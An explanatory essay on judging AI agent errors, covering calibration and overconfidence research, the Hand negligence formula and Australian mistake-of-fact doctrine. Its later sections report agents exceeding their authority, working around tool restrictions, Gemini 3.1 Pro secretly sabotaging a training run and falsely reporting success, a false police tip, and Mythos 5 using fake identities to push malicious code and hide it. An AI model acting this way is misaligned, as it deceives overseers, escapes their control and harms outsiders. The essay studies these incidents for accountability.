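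Researchers use two standard measures of these gaps. For the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort a system's judgements into groups with similar confidence, then average the differences between accuracy *a* and confidence *c*, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ*ₖ* (*nₖ*/*N*) × |*aₖ* − *cₖ*|

Here *nₖ* is the number of judgements in group *k* and *N* is the total. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence *p* in each judgement and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the judgement was right and 0 if it was wrong:

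Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ*ᵢ* (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Lower is better on both measures. Three agents that each delete 1,000 tables would score as follows:

| Stated confidence | Errors | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 50 | 0 | 0.048 |
| 95% every time | 90 | 0.04 | 0.084 |
| 99% for 900 tables and 59% for the other 100 | 9 + 41 = 50 | 0 | 0.033 |

The agents in the first and last rows make the same number of errors, and both have a perfect ECE. But 41 of the last agent's errors fall among the 100 tables it had doubts about, so checking only those would prevent most of the damage. The Brier score rewards this ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. Researchers also measure it separately as the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

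In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could say "30%" every morning without looking at the sky and be perfectly calibrated. So good calibration doesn't show that an agent looked at the evidence in front of it.

Whether an agent looks overconfident also depends on which cases investigators count. Suppose an agent always claims 95% confidence, but is right about 99% of the files it opens and only 80% of the tables it deletes. If it opens four files for every table it deletes, its overall accuracy is about 95%, even though it is seriously overconfident about deletions. Investigators should therefore compare the lost orders with other deletions.

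### Why models guess

Models often present guesses as facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Some errors of this kind are a normal result of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But models at this stage are often well calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

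Kalai and colleagues argue that confident guessing persists largely because of how developers score tests. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, including SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software and scores only if the repair passes the software's tests. An agent trained for scores like these gains nothing by stopping to ask which of two tables is live.

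They propose deducting points for wrong answers. If the testers want a model to answer only when its confidence is above *t*, they should deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero, the score for "I don't know". Multiplying by (1 − *t*) turns that condition into *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The term *pt* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves *p* > *t*. A threshold of 50% therefore needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 points and 90% needs 9. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

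The instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does may each be right under a different penalty for wrong answers. With a stated threshold, testers can also check whether a model declines more questions as the threshold rises.

The argument proves that ordinary scoring rewards guessing. It does not measure how much of today's overconfidence comes from that scoring, and the proposal doesn't account for some errors being far worse than others. The argument still helps in deciding what to fix after an incident. If the agent guessed because its training never rewarded stopping, a clearer table name will prevent a repeat of this guess but not other guesses.

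### How well agents predict their own failures

An agent takes a series of actions, any of which may go wrong, so it has to judge its chances across the whole series. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model gained $1 for each accepted contract it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Every model expected to succeed more than half the time, even after watching itself fail. Several Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract, but mainly because they declined more work, and they barely improved at telling which tasks they could do.

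The researchers also gave models longer software repairs and asked for a new estimate after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models gained information about the task. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

In early 2026, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested newer models on 100 harder repairs (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*). After each repair, another agent built on the same model read the finished code, without running the tests, and estimated the chance that it worked. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the true success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

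When Kaddour and colleagues had agents judge unfinished work, the agents usually grew less confident as the task went on, unlike the Claude Sonnet models in the earlier study. But the agents' confidence fell about as much for repairs that later succeeded as for those that failed. Growing doubt or steady confidence partway through a task is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the agent will succeed.

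Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found the same weakness in long research tasks. They asked five open-weight models for their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but no measure they tried scored above 0.60 halfway through. One likely reason is that agents often drop one line of search and start another, so their early confidence is about a plan they later abandon. Agents switched in this way in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches.

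Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the last step to check the agent's confidence, and starting again if it is low. That is good advice for research, where a wrong answer does little damage until someone relies on it. But it would not have saved the orders, because a deletion often comes in the middle of a task, when the agent's confidence is least informative, and starting again does not restore the deleted table.

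How confident an agent sounds is also a poor guide to whether it is right. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed no doubt in 75% of their wrong answers, and 40% of the answers in which they expressed no doubt were wrong. Models were especially bad at admitting that a question left out information they needed. When they answered such questions anyway, they mentioned the gap or stated an assumption in only 27 of 471 answers. A request to "clear out the old test data" has this kind of gap because it doesn't name the tables.

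Training can make an agent's confidence more reliable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to state at each step their chance of completing the task successfully, using the final outcomes as the standard. A weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal, which suggests that the unreliable mid-task confidence found in other studies can be avoided. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead uses a separate program to estimate the chance of success from the record of the whole run. As such methods spread, developers will find it harder to excuse an agent's overconfidence as a limit of the technology.

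A model's stated probability may be inaccurate even when it predicts the model's choices well. An investigator therefore has to work out separately how confident the agent should have been. One way is to collect other tables with "staging" in their names and a test customer in the first few rows, and count how many held test data.

### When a small doubt calls for a check

If 97 out of 100 such tables hold test data, an agent should be 97% confident that any given one does. Whether it may delete one without checking again depends on how much harm a wrong deletion would do and how much effort the check would take.

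Judge Learned Hand put this comparison into a formula in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), an appeal about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. On 4 January 1944, the *Anna C* broke away from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug had adjusted its ropes badly. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left 21 hours earlier.

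Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the size *L* of the resulting loss and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

The probability and the loss vary with the circumstances. In this case, tugs were constantly moving barges around a crowded wartime harbour, and their crews were likely to rush. The Second Circuit held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking. But Hand wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and he left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

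For the agent, the precaution is the query for the newest row. Suppose deleting live orders would cost the company 1,000, in whatever unit it likes, and the query costs 0.5. At 97% confidence, the expected loss from deleting the table unchecked is:

0.03 × 1,000 = 30

The expected loss from skipping the query is sixty times the cost of running it, so the agent was careless to skip it, even though its confidence was exactly right. A query that detected live orders in only one of every 50 cases where they existed would still save 0.6 on average, which is more than it costs. A query that always worked would be worth running unless the agent could justifiably be more than 99.95% confident.

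The agent also had the choice of leaving the table alone. Here the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests is useful, with real gains and losses in place of points. If clearing out a test table is worth 10 to the company, an error costs 100 times what a success gains. Setting *t*/(1 − *t*) equal to 100 gives a threshold of about 99%. The agent's options at 97% confidence were:

| Option | Expected gain |
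|---|---|
| Delete the table at once | 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 1,000 = −20.3 |
| Leave it alone | 0 |
| Run a reliable query, then delete the table only if it holds test data | 0.97 × 10 − 0.5 = 9.2 |

Even abandoning the job would have been better than deleting the table unchecked.

The result changes when errors are easy to repair. Suppose the company has good backups and can restore any table at a cost of 2. At 95% confidence, the expected loss per deletion is only 0.1, so a check costing 0.5 isn't worth making. Over 1,000 deletions, the agent would make about 50 errors, which would cost 100 in total to repair, but it would save 500 by not checking. The Australian rule under which the crayfish fisherman was convicted makes no exception for cases where a check costs more than the loss it would prevent.

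The formula has to use the probability that the evidence supports, which may differ from the agent's own estimate. An agent that is 99.99% confident will put the expected loss at 0.1 and skip a check that costs 0.5. Barkan and colleagues found a similar pattern in models, whose decisions about contracts were roughly rational given their inflated estimates. If the evidence supports only 97% confidence, this agent is negligent, whereas one that knows the risk is 3% and goes ahead without checking is closer to reckless.

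Nobody can price a lost medical record precisely, and the formula adds up costs and benefits without considering that customers may bear the loss while the company keeps the savings. Hand offered the algebra only as a possible way to make the idea clearer. The formula is poor evidence of carelessness when its two sides are close, but rough figures are enough when they are far apart. For the orders, the estimated loss could be fifty times too high and the query would still be worth running.

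### Checks that could prove the agent wrong

When an investigator reviews an agent's checks, what they could have revealed matters more than how many there were. The agent could have read another ten rows from the top of the table, but it would have found only ten more test customers, left over from before the company switched its business to that table. Reading the newest row was a much better check because it could have shown that the agent was wrong.

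*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) similarly found that tools for gathering evidence tended to make agents severely overconfident, while tools for verifying results kept their confidence closer to their accuracy. An agent that has collected a lot of material may therefore become more confident without having tested its conclusion.

Kaddour and colleagues told their reviewing agents to look for bugs before estimating whether a repair worked. In one case where the repair failed, the ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave it 25%. Across all the tasks, bug-hunting reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

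Not all of that improvement came from better judgement. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its confidence in good and bad repairs alike, and a simple statistical correction would have improved its calibration more. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro lowered their confidence more in repairs that failed than in repairs that worked, which suggests that they found real problems, though 100 tasks were too few to be sure. The bug-hunting review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, and the extra 29 cents is a small burden in Hand's sense if a bad repair could bring down a company's website.

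### The reasonable person as a standard

An investigator can use Hand's formula to compare only the precautions that somebody has thought of. To call the agent careless, the investigator must also show that it should have thought of the query, and that requires a standard to compare the agent against.

The obvious standard of comparison is a careful human. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that AI researchers should aim for the behaviour that courts already expect of people. The law's reasonable person is more careful than the average person, who may sometimes text while driving. The standard also makes little allowance for a defendant's limited abilities. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack on the edge of his land and ignored a neighbour's repeated warnings that it might catch fire. After it burned down the neighbour's property, he said he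 had not been intelligent enough to foresee the fire, but the court still held him liable. The Attorney-General's Department likewise thinks Australian courts are unlikely to accept a less reasonable mistake from someone whose judgement was impaired.

Rane applies the same reasoning to models and the people behind them. A model's record of erratic behavior does not excuse its next error, because it makes that error foreseeable. The people who deploy the model should therefore take precautions, even if they cannot predict exactly what will go wrong. Rane thinks the type of error matters as well as the number, because people can work around mistakes they understand. A company can protect itself much more easily against an agent that mixes up tables that have misleading names than against one that makes the same number of errors but sometimes deletes a table called "live_orders" for no apparent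 reason.

A comparison between an AI agent and a person should account for what each can know and do. A database administrator might have heard colleagues talking about the switch to the new table, while the agent had only its instructions and whatever it could look up. But the agent could query every table in the system in the time a person would need to check one, so it has less excuse for skipping a check. Rane treats the human standard as the minimum we should demand when AI systems take over decisions that affect people. That seems right for easy checks like this one, which a competent administrator would make before deleting anything.

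### Comparing an agent with other AI systems

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a statement a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Whether a statement meets this test depends on the information the system had, how well AI systems of the time understood the subject, and the standards appropriate to the field. The test ignores the system's reasons for making the statement. One advantage is that a system that weighs evidence in a biased way cannot escape the test by sincerely believing whatever it is useful to say.

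The test is about statements, but it adapts well to actions. The agent's information includes anything it could easily have looked up, so the order from that morning counts even though the agent never read it. If the agent could not have found any record of the switch to the new table, Evans and colleagues would plausibly hold the owner responsible, as can happen under the Australian rule about employees.

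They suggest finding out what was feasible by putting other AI systems in as similar a situation as possible. Their example is a system that sells hats and claims that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. If almost every other system built for similar work would describe the hats more accurately, or admit that it didn't know, the claim was negligent. The particular system's own abilities don't count, for much the same reason that the owner of the haystack lost his case. If they did, a company could lower the standard by deploying a weaker model.

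The engineers could start several current models from the point just before the deletion and run each of them 20 times. If most runs query the newest row, the check was clearly feasible. The engineers could also run 20 fresh copies of the original model to see how typical the failure was, though the answer would not make the deletion reasonable. If 18 copies make the check, the original agent had an unusual lapse, and if none do, the model has a consistent defect.

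### When every model makes the same mistake

Comparing the agent with other models may not reveal blind spots they share, because developers train models on similar text and reward them for similar things. If all the other models would also have deleted the orders, the agent would pass this test.

Kaddour and colleagues found that agreement between models can be very weak evidence that they are right. Before the work began, their three models, from three different companies, agreed about whether a repair would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-hunting instructions, all three agreed less often, in 44% of cases, and their shared predictions were more reliable but still correct only 38% of the time.

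Courts have dealt with the same weakness in whole industries. In *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) considered two barges that sank in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. The tugs towing them had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. Only one company had equipped its tugs with radios, but Hand did not accept the industry's practice as an excuse. He wrote that a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful devices (reprinted in Whitney, *Economics 319*). He also wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission", a passage later courts have quoted (Go Syfert, *The Tj Hooper*).

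Common practice among models is evidence of what is reasonable, but not proof. Evans and colleagues suggest that when all the systems in a field share the same bad incentives, evaluators could build their own system for comparison. They accept that doing this across many fields would be expensive, and that evaluators would have to decide how much weight to give truthfulness against the system's main job.

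For a single incident, it is easier for the engineers to take an existing model, give it the same tools and information, and tell it to look for evidence that the table is live before deleting it. If it finds the morning's order, a better system was feasible with one extra line of instructions, even if no model would have looked without being told. The instruction should not mention the newest row, since that would give away the answer. The model also should not have far more resources than the original system, because Evans and colleagues would limit the resources of benchmark systems to keep the comparison fair.

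The best standard for judging a harmful action is what a careful system would have believed and checked. Where people already do the same work, the minimum is what a careful human would have believed and checked. This standard is stricter than common practice but does not demand perfection, because the engineers have to show that an available system could have done better at a reasonable cost.

### A standard that rises with each release

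If a system is compared with the best feasible system, the standard will rise whenever a better model comes out. Evans and colleagues expect and welcome this. Early standards can be lenient because people know not to trust weak systems, whose falsehoods are easy to spot. Later systems will be better at both misleading people and avoiding errors, so the rules should become stricter.

A rising standard would be unfair if investigators applied it to past actions. The agent that deleted the orders in March should be compared with the systems and tools available in March. A model released in November may notice at once that the table is live, but that affects only what companies should expect of agents from then on. Investigators should also avoid hindsight when they choose evidence. Rane notes that courts judge police use of force from the point of view of a reasonable officer at the scene. An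 investigator should likewise use only what the agent knew or could have found out before the deletion.

It is harder to judge a company that keeps using an old agent after much safer ones become available. The company may have become more careless even though the agent has not. Hand's formula applies here too, with the cost of upgrading as the burden. Replacing an agent that sorts photographs may not be worth the trouble, but continuing to use an outdated one to manage customer records could be as hard to defend as sending out a tug without a radio.

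Newer models matter less to the standard when a weak system can compensate for its limits. Evans and colleagues require only that a system be aware of what it does and doesn't know. It does not have to answer every question, and it can always decline or state its doubts. An agent that cannot tell live orders from test data can still query the newest row, make a backup or ask an engineer. The agent that lost the orders could have done any of these without being more intelligent.

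## Whether the act would have been right if the belief had been true

An honest and reasonable mistake excuses an act only if the act would have been acceptable had the person's belief been true. The High Court of Australia explained this condition in *Bell v Tasmania* (2021). Suppose the agent had queried the newest row of the order table, but a database fault had returned an old one, and the agent then deleted the orders in the honest and reasonable belief that they were test data. It would still have no excuse if the company had forbidden any deletion without an engineer's approval.

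### A mistake about which crime

In October 2018, Chauncey Bell injected a 15-year-old girl with methylamphetamine at his home in Tasmania. Prosecutors charged him with supplying a controlled drug to a child. Bell told the police that she had said she was 20 and that he had believed her. Both sides accepted that the prosecution did not have to prove he knew her age, so his belief could help him only through the excuse of honest and reasonable mistake.

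The trial judge told the jury that Bell's belief made no difference, and all seven High Court judges agreed. Supplying the drug to an adult is also an offence in Tasmania, though the maximum sentence is four years instead of 21. So even if the facts had been as Bell claimed to believe, he would have been committing a crime when he injected her, and the excuse is meant to protect people who would have been blameless.

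Bell's lawyer argued for an easier condition, under which the believed facts had only to clear him of the offence charged. Edelman and Gleeson JJ, who gave the fullest reasons, rejected this, citing older examples. In *Bergin v Stack* (1953), a steward sold alcohol in an unlicensed club and said he had thought it was licensed. His belief did not excuse him, because he made the sale at 6.40 pm, when even a licensed club could not sell alcohol. In another example, a burglar is charged with an offence that applies only after 9 pm, but he thought it was earlier. If his mistake were a complete defence, he might escape conviction, because a charge of daytime burglary would also fail.

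### How innocent the act must be

The judges found four versions of the condition in earlier cases. Each has a counterpart for an agent that wrongly believes it is deleting test data:

| On the believed facts, the act must involve | The agent would lose its excuse if |
|---|---|
| No moral or legal wrong | It knew that a colleague still needed the test data |
| No offence and no civil wrong | Deleting the test data would break a contract with a client |
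| No offence (the High Court's choice) | The company had forbidden any deletion without approval |
| Not the offence charged | Never, if the complaint is only that it deleted live orders |

The High Court rejected the first two versions because criminal punishment does not exist to enforce private obligations or suppress immorality, and because an ethical standard is vaguer than a legal one. The first reason doesn't apply to engineers, who want to prevent a repeat, not to punish anyone. Vagueness is still a problem, since an agent needs to know in advance what it will be judged by. A sensible version for agents would include their instructions, the law, and any standards of honesty and avoiding harm that their developer has published. Instructions alone would be too narrow, because nobody writes down everything an agent must not do.

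Edelman and Gleeson JJ also set a limit on the condition. If a man charged with importing heroin says he reasonably believed the package held watches, prosecutors cannot defeat this excuse with new evidence that watches were dutiable and that he had no licence to import them. A defendant is entitled to know what he is accused of, and a trial about heroin should not turn into one about customs duty. Similarly, if the agent's belief about the orders was otherwise a good excuse, an investigator should not reject it because the agent also saved its log in the wrong folder.

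### When a mistake reduces the fault

Kiefel CJ and Keane J accepted that the rule is "blunt". A man who reasonably thinks he is supplying an adult is less to blame than one who knows he is supplying a child, but both are guilty of the same offence under the rule. A judge can allow for the difference only in the sentence. Bell's claim carried little weight even in sentencing, because a second jury, trying him for a sexual offence against the same girl, did not accept that he had honestly and reasonably believed she was old enough.

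Queensland's Criminal Code has a more precise rule. It makes people who act under an honest and reasonable mistake responsible only to the extent they would have been if the facts had been as they believed. The *Model Penal Code* does something similar in section 2.04(2). Someone who would have been guilty of another offence on the supposed facts can't use the mistake as a defence, but the mistake lowers the grade of the conviction to that of the other offence. The burglar who misjudged the time is convicted, but only at the level of a daytime burglary. Edelman and Gleeson JJ doubted whether judges could develop a rule like Queensland's, because it might treat someone as having committed an offence that did not take place. The *Model Penal Code* largely avoids this problem by changing the grade but not the offence.

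For an agent, the graded approach seems better than the blunt one. The engineers would treat the agent as having deliberately deleted test data without approval, because that is what it thought it was doing. They would then work separately on why it ignored the approval rule and why the database gave it an old row. A single verdict of "destroyed live orders" would obscure the first problem because the second caused more damage.

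In Australian law, the condition that the act would have been right if the belief had been true applies only to the excuse of mistake. If an accusation requires that the agent knew a fact, an honest mistake about that fact still defeats it, even if the agent had no permission to delete anything.

### Mistakes about the rules

It would not have helped Bell to say he thought it was legal to give adults methylamphetamine, because courts generally refuse to excuse mistakes of law. The agent makes a mistake of fact if it thinks the table holds test data, but a mistake about the rules if it knows the orders are live and thinks company policy lets it delete anything more than a month old.

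There are three usual reasons for refusing to accept ignorance of the law as an excuse. The first is that such ignorance is easy to claim and hard to disprove. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court judge, argued in *The Common Law* (1881) that the excuse would encourage ignorance when lawmakers want people to know and obey the law. The legal scholar Jerome Hall objected on principle that judging people by the law as they believed it to be would in effect make the law whatever each defendant thought it was.

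The first reason is weaker for agents, because engineers can ask fresh copies of the agent what the policy allows and see whether the error recurs. Holmes's reason applies mostly to developers, who would have less incentive to teach a model its limits if misunderstanding those limits excused the model's actions. Hall's reason applies in full, because a company that forbids deletions without approval gains nothing from the rule if each agent may decide what it means.

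Some mistakes of law do excuse. The *Model Penal Code* allows a defense for a person who relied on an official statement of the law that later turned out to be wrong, or who did not know of a law that had not been published or otherwise made reasonably available. An agent has the same kind of excuse if its operator misstated its limits or kept them in a document it could not open. A mistake about property law can also excuse someone in the way a mistake of fact does. A man who takes a bicycle because he misunderstands a contract and believes he owns it is not a thief, just as someone who picks up the wrong coat by mistake is not.

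### Believing that one has permission

Agents often make mistakes about their own authority. These can be mistakes of fact, about what somebody said or did to give permission, or mistakes about a rule, since the limits of the permission may depend on how a rule is interpreted. In one relevant offence, English law treats knowledge of authority as part of the fault element. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person who gains unauthorised access to a computer is guilty only if he knows that the access is unauthorised.

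It helps to ask what would have shown the agent that it was wrong:

| The agent's false belief | What would have corrected it | Could it excuse the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer approved this deletion | The message history | Yes, if the belief was reasonable |
| The clean-up job covers this table | Asking whoever assigned the job | Yes, if the wording was unclear and the agent could not easily ask |
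| The approval rule does not apply to small tables | Reading the rule | No, unless someone had misstated the rule |
| The engineers would agree if they knew how useful this was | Asking them | Rarely |

The last belief has some support in law. Under English theft law, a person who takes something is not dishonest if they believe the owner would have consented had the owner known the circumstances. That rule is sensible for someone who borrows milk from a neighbour who is out, because they can't ask. It gives much less of an excuse to an agent that can message an engineer, and no excuse if the engineer has already refused.

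*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026) reports that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 15.4% to 23.7% between models but varied little with the software that connected the models to their tools. Completing the task did not mean that an agent had stayed within its authority, since 1,209 of the 6,327 completed runs included something the user had not authorised.

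We cannot tell from these rates what the agents believed, so some of the runs may have involved reasonable misreadings of a request. Two results suggest that misreading does not explain all of them. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. If they had mostly been reading their instructions too hastily, more reasoning should have lowered the rate. On matched pairs of tasks, they also overstepped at similar rates whether or not this directly harmed someone's safety or privacy. In the harmless cases, an agent may be right that nobody will suffer, but that does not give it the user's permission.

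*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (November 2026) tested 13 models, in a total of 25,207 runs, on tasks that an agent could finish within its authority but that also put extra, useful-looking data within its reach. The most common failure was collecting too much data early on. An agent that did this could not truthfully say that the task required it. Even if the agent sincerely thought so, its belief would not pass the test in *Bell*, because needing a file for a task does not give the agent permission to open it.

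Sometimes an agent makes no mistake about its authority. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to train away another model's ability to report on its own inner states. The agent had objected on welfare grounds, and the project lead had told it that the decision was final. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the training in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced the approved data with zeros and then reported a routine success. It intervened openly in eight more runs, and most of the other models did so in at least some of theirs. Gemini may have been right about welfare, but it knew the project lead's decision. It disagreed about what the laboratory ought to do, and no mistake of fact could excuse the false report.

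The same paper describes a simulated case in which a founder closing his company asked GPT-5.5 to tidy a list of assets. He said that one line, a $35,000 transfer to himself, came from an old planning exercise. If that were true, removing the line should have raised the total by $35,000. GPT-5.5 instead replaced it with a vague "reserve" and left the total at $180,000, the figure the founder had been giving investors. That edit would have been misleading even if his story had been true, so believing him would not excuse it.

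### Working around a restriction

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by Claude models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data available only with a token or for a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web-fetching tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered the actions much less severe than the incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

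Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). These are unlikely to be mistakes of fact, because a model that works around a restriction has usually noticed it. An agent that finds a way past a payment page can hardly have thought the data were free. It may have thought that the charge did not matter for a test, but that is a belief about the rules rather than the facts.

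The link-shortening cases are less clear-cut. A fetching tool may refuse an address because somebody chose to block it or because the tool is badly made. If the model reasonably mistook a deliberate limit for a bug, its workaround would have been acceptable had the belief been true, just as an employee may use the stairs when the lift is broken. An investigator would want to know what the error message said, to judge whether the mistake was reasonable.

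In the best-known case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it from Anthropic in October.

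Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. The model could therefore have believed correctly that it was generally allowed to submit forms. That belief would still not excuse the tip, because permission to submit a form does not include permission to invent a witness in a murder case. A standard based only on an agent's instructions is therefore too narrow.

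The model cannot have seen anyone near the scene, so it was not reporting a sincere memory. It might have believed that the form was a dummy and that nobody would read the tip. If that had been true, the tip would have been harmless, but the belief would have been hard to justify because the pages were real ones chosen at random, even though the task was artificial. More likely, the model never considered who would read the tip, in which case it made no mistake of fact.

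### Deception in a security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a more serious case on 4 August. In July it tested seven models in 122 runs of security challenges on simulated networks, such as finding a protected piece of data. It deliberately gave the agents access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

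In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, a real person with no part in the test, to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the attempt caused harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

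Mythos 5 could have held three beliefs that might count in its favour. The first is that nobody had forbidden what it did. This was true, because AISI had not told it to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. But the lack of a prohibition did not give it permission. Few people hired to test one company's locks would think they could trick a stranger across the street just because nobody had told them not to.

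The agent could also have believed that the challenge had no permitted solution. In a number of runs, AISI set up the prompt wrongly, which led the agent to think it could succeed only by exceeding the intended scope. This resembles relying on an official misstatement, so AISI shares some of the responsibility. The belief might excuse an agent for exploring more of the network than intended, but it cannot excuse deceiving a stranger, because an agent that really faces an impossible task should say so and stop. In some runs, agents behaved the same way even though their instructions were sufficient to solve the task properly.

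The third belief, that the maintainer was part of the exercise, could in principle excuse the act. Security exercises often include invented employees for participants to fool. If AISI had planted the maintainer as such a target, tricking him might have been the intended solution. Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", and AISI wrote in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

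### Whether a simulation makes it acceptable

One argument is that an agent meets the condition in *Bell* if it sincerely and reasonably thinks that everything around it is a simulation, because on the facts as it believes them there is no victim. A pilot who deliberately crashes a flight simulator, for example, has not endangered any passengers. Evaluators also ask models to attack practice systems, and it would be perverse to ask for an attack and then count it as misconduct.

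One objection is that a simulated act can still be a forbidden one. Many tests simulate a workplace with its own rules to see whether the agent will keep them. An agent that breaks them has done what it was told not to do, even if the workplace isn't real. Lynch and colleagues also point to a line in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which asks it to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". Even if a model under that rule were right that it was in a simulation, its act would still fall under a different prohibition, as Bell's would have if the girl had been 20.

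A workable reading of the consistency rule is that a model should check whether the act would be allowed if the setting were real. If the rule required models to refuse every staged attack, nobody could run a security exercise. Attacking the system named in the task would be allowed, because the people in charge of it have agreed, but deceiving an outsider would not. So a wrong action may be an honest mistake if the model believed "this person is one of the targets I was given", but believing "this is all simulated" is not enough by itself.

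*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives evaluators a further reason to take bad behaviour in simulations seriously as a warning. Some models say that they are in a simulation even when they are not, so they may behave the same way in real use. This does not settle whether a model that was right about being in a simulation did anything wrong. Similarly, a driver who is careless on an empty practice track shows us something about his driving, even though he has put no one at risk.

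A belief that would have made the act acceptable excuses it only if the person acted on that belief. Edelman and Gleeson JJ, quoting the legal philosopher John Gardner, described an excuse as resting on beliefs "on the strength of which" someone acted. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested whether Mythos 5 had acted on such a belief. They returned it to the point just before it submitted the malicious code and edited its summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let it continue, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

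After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it was left to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's.

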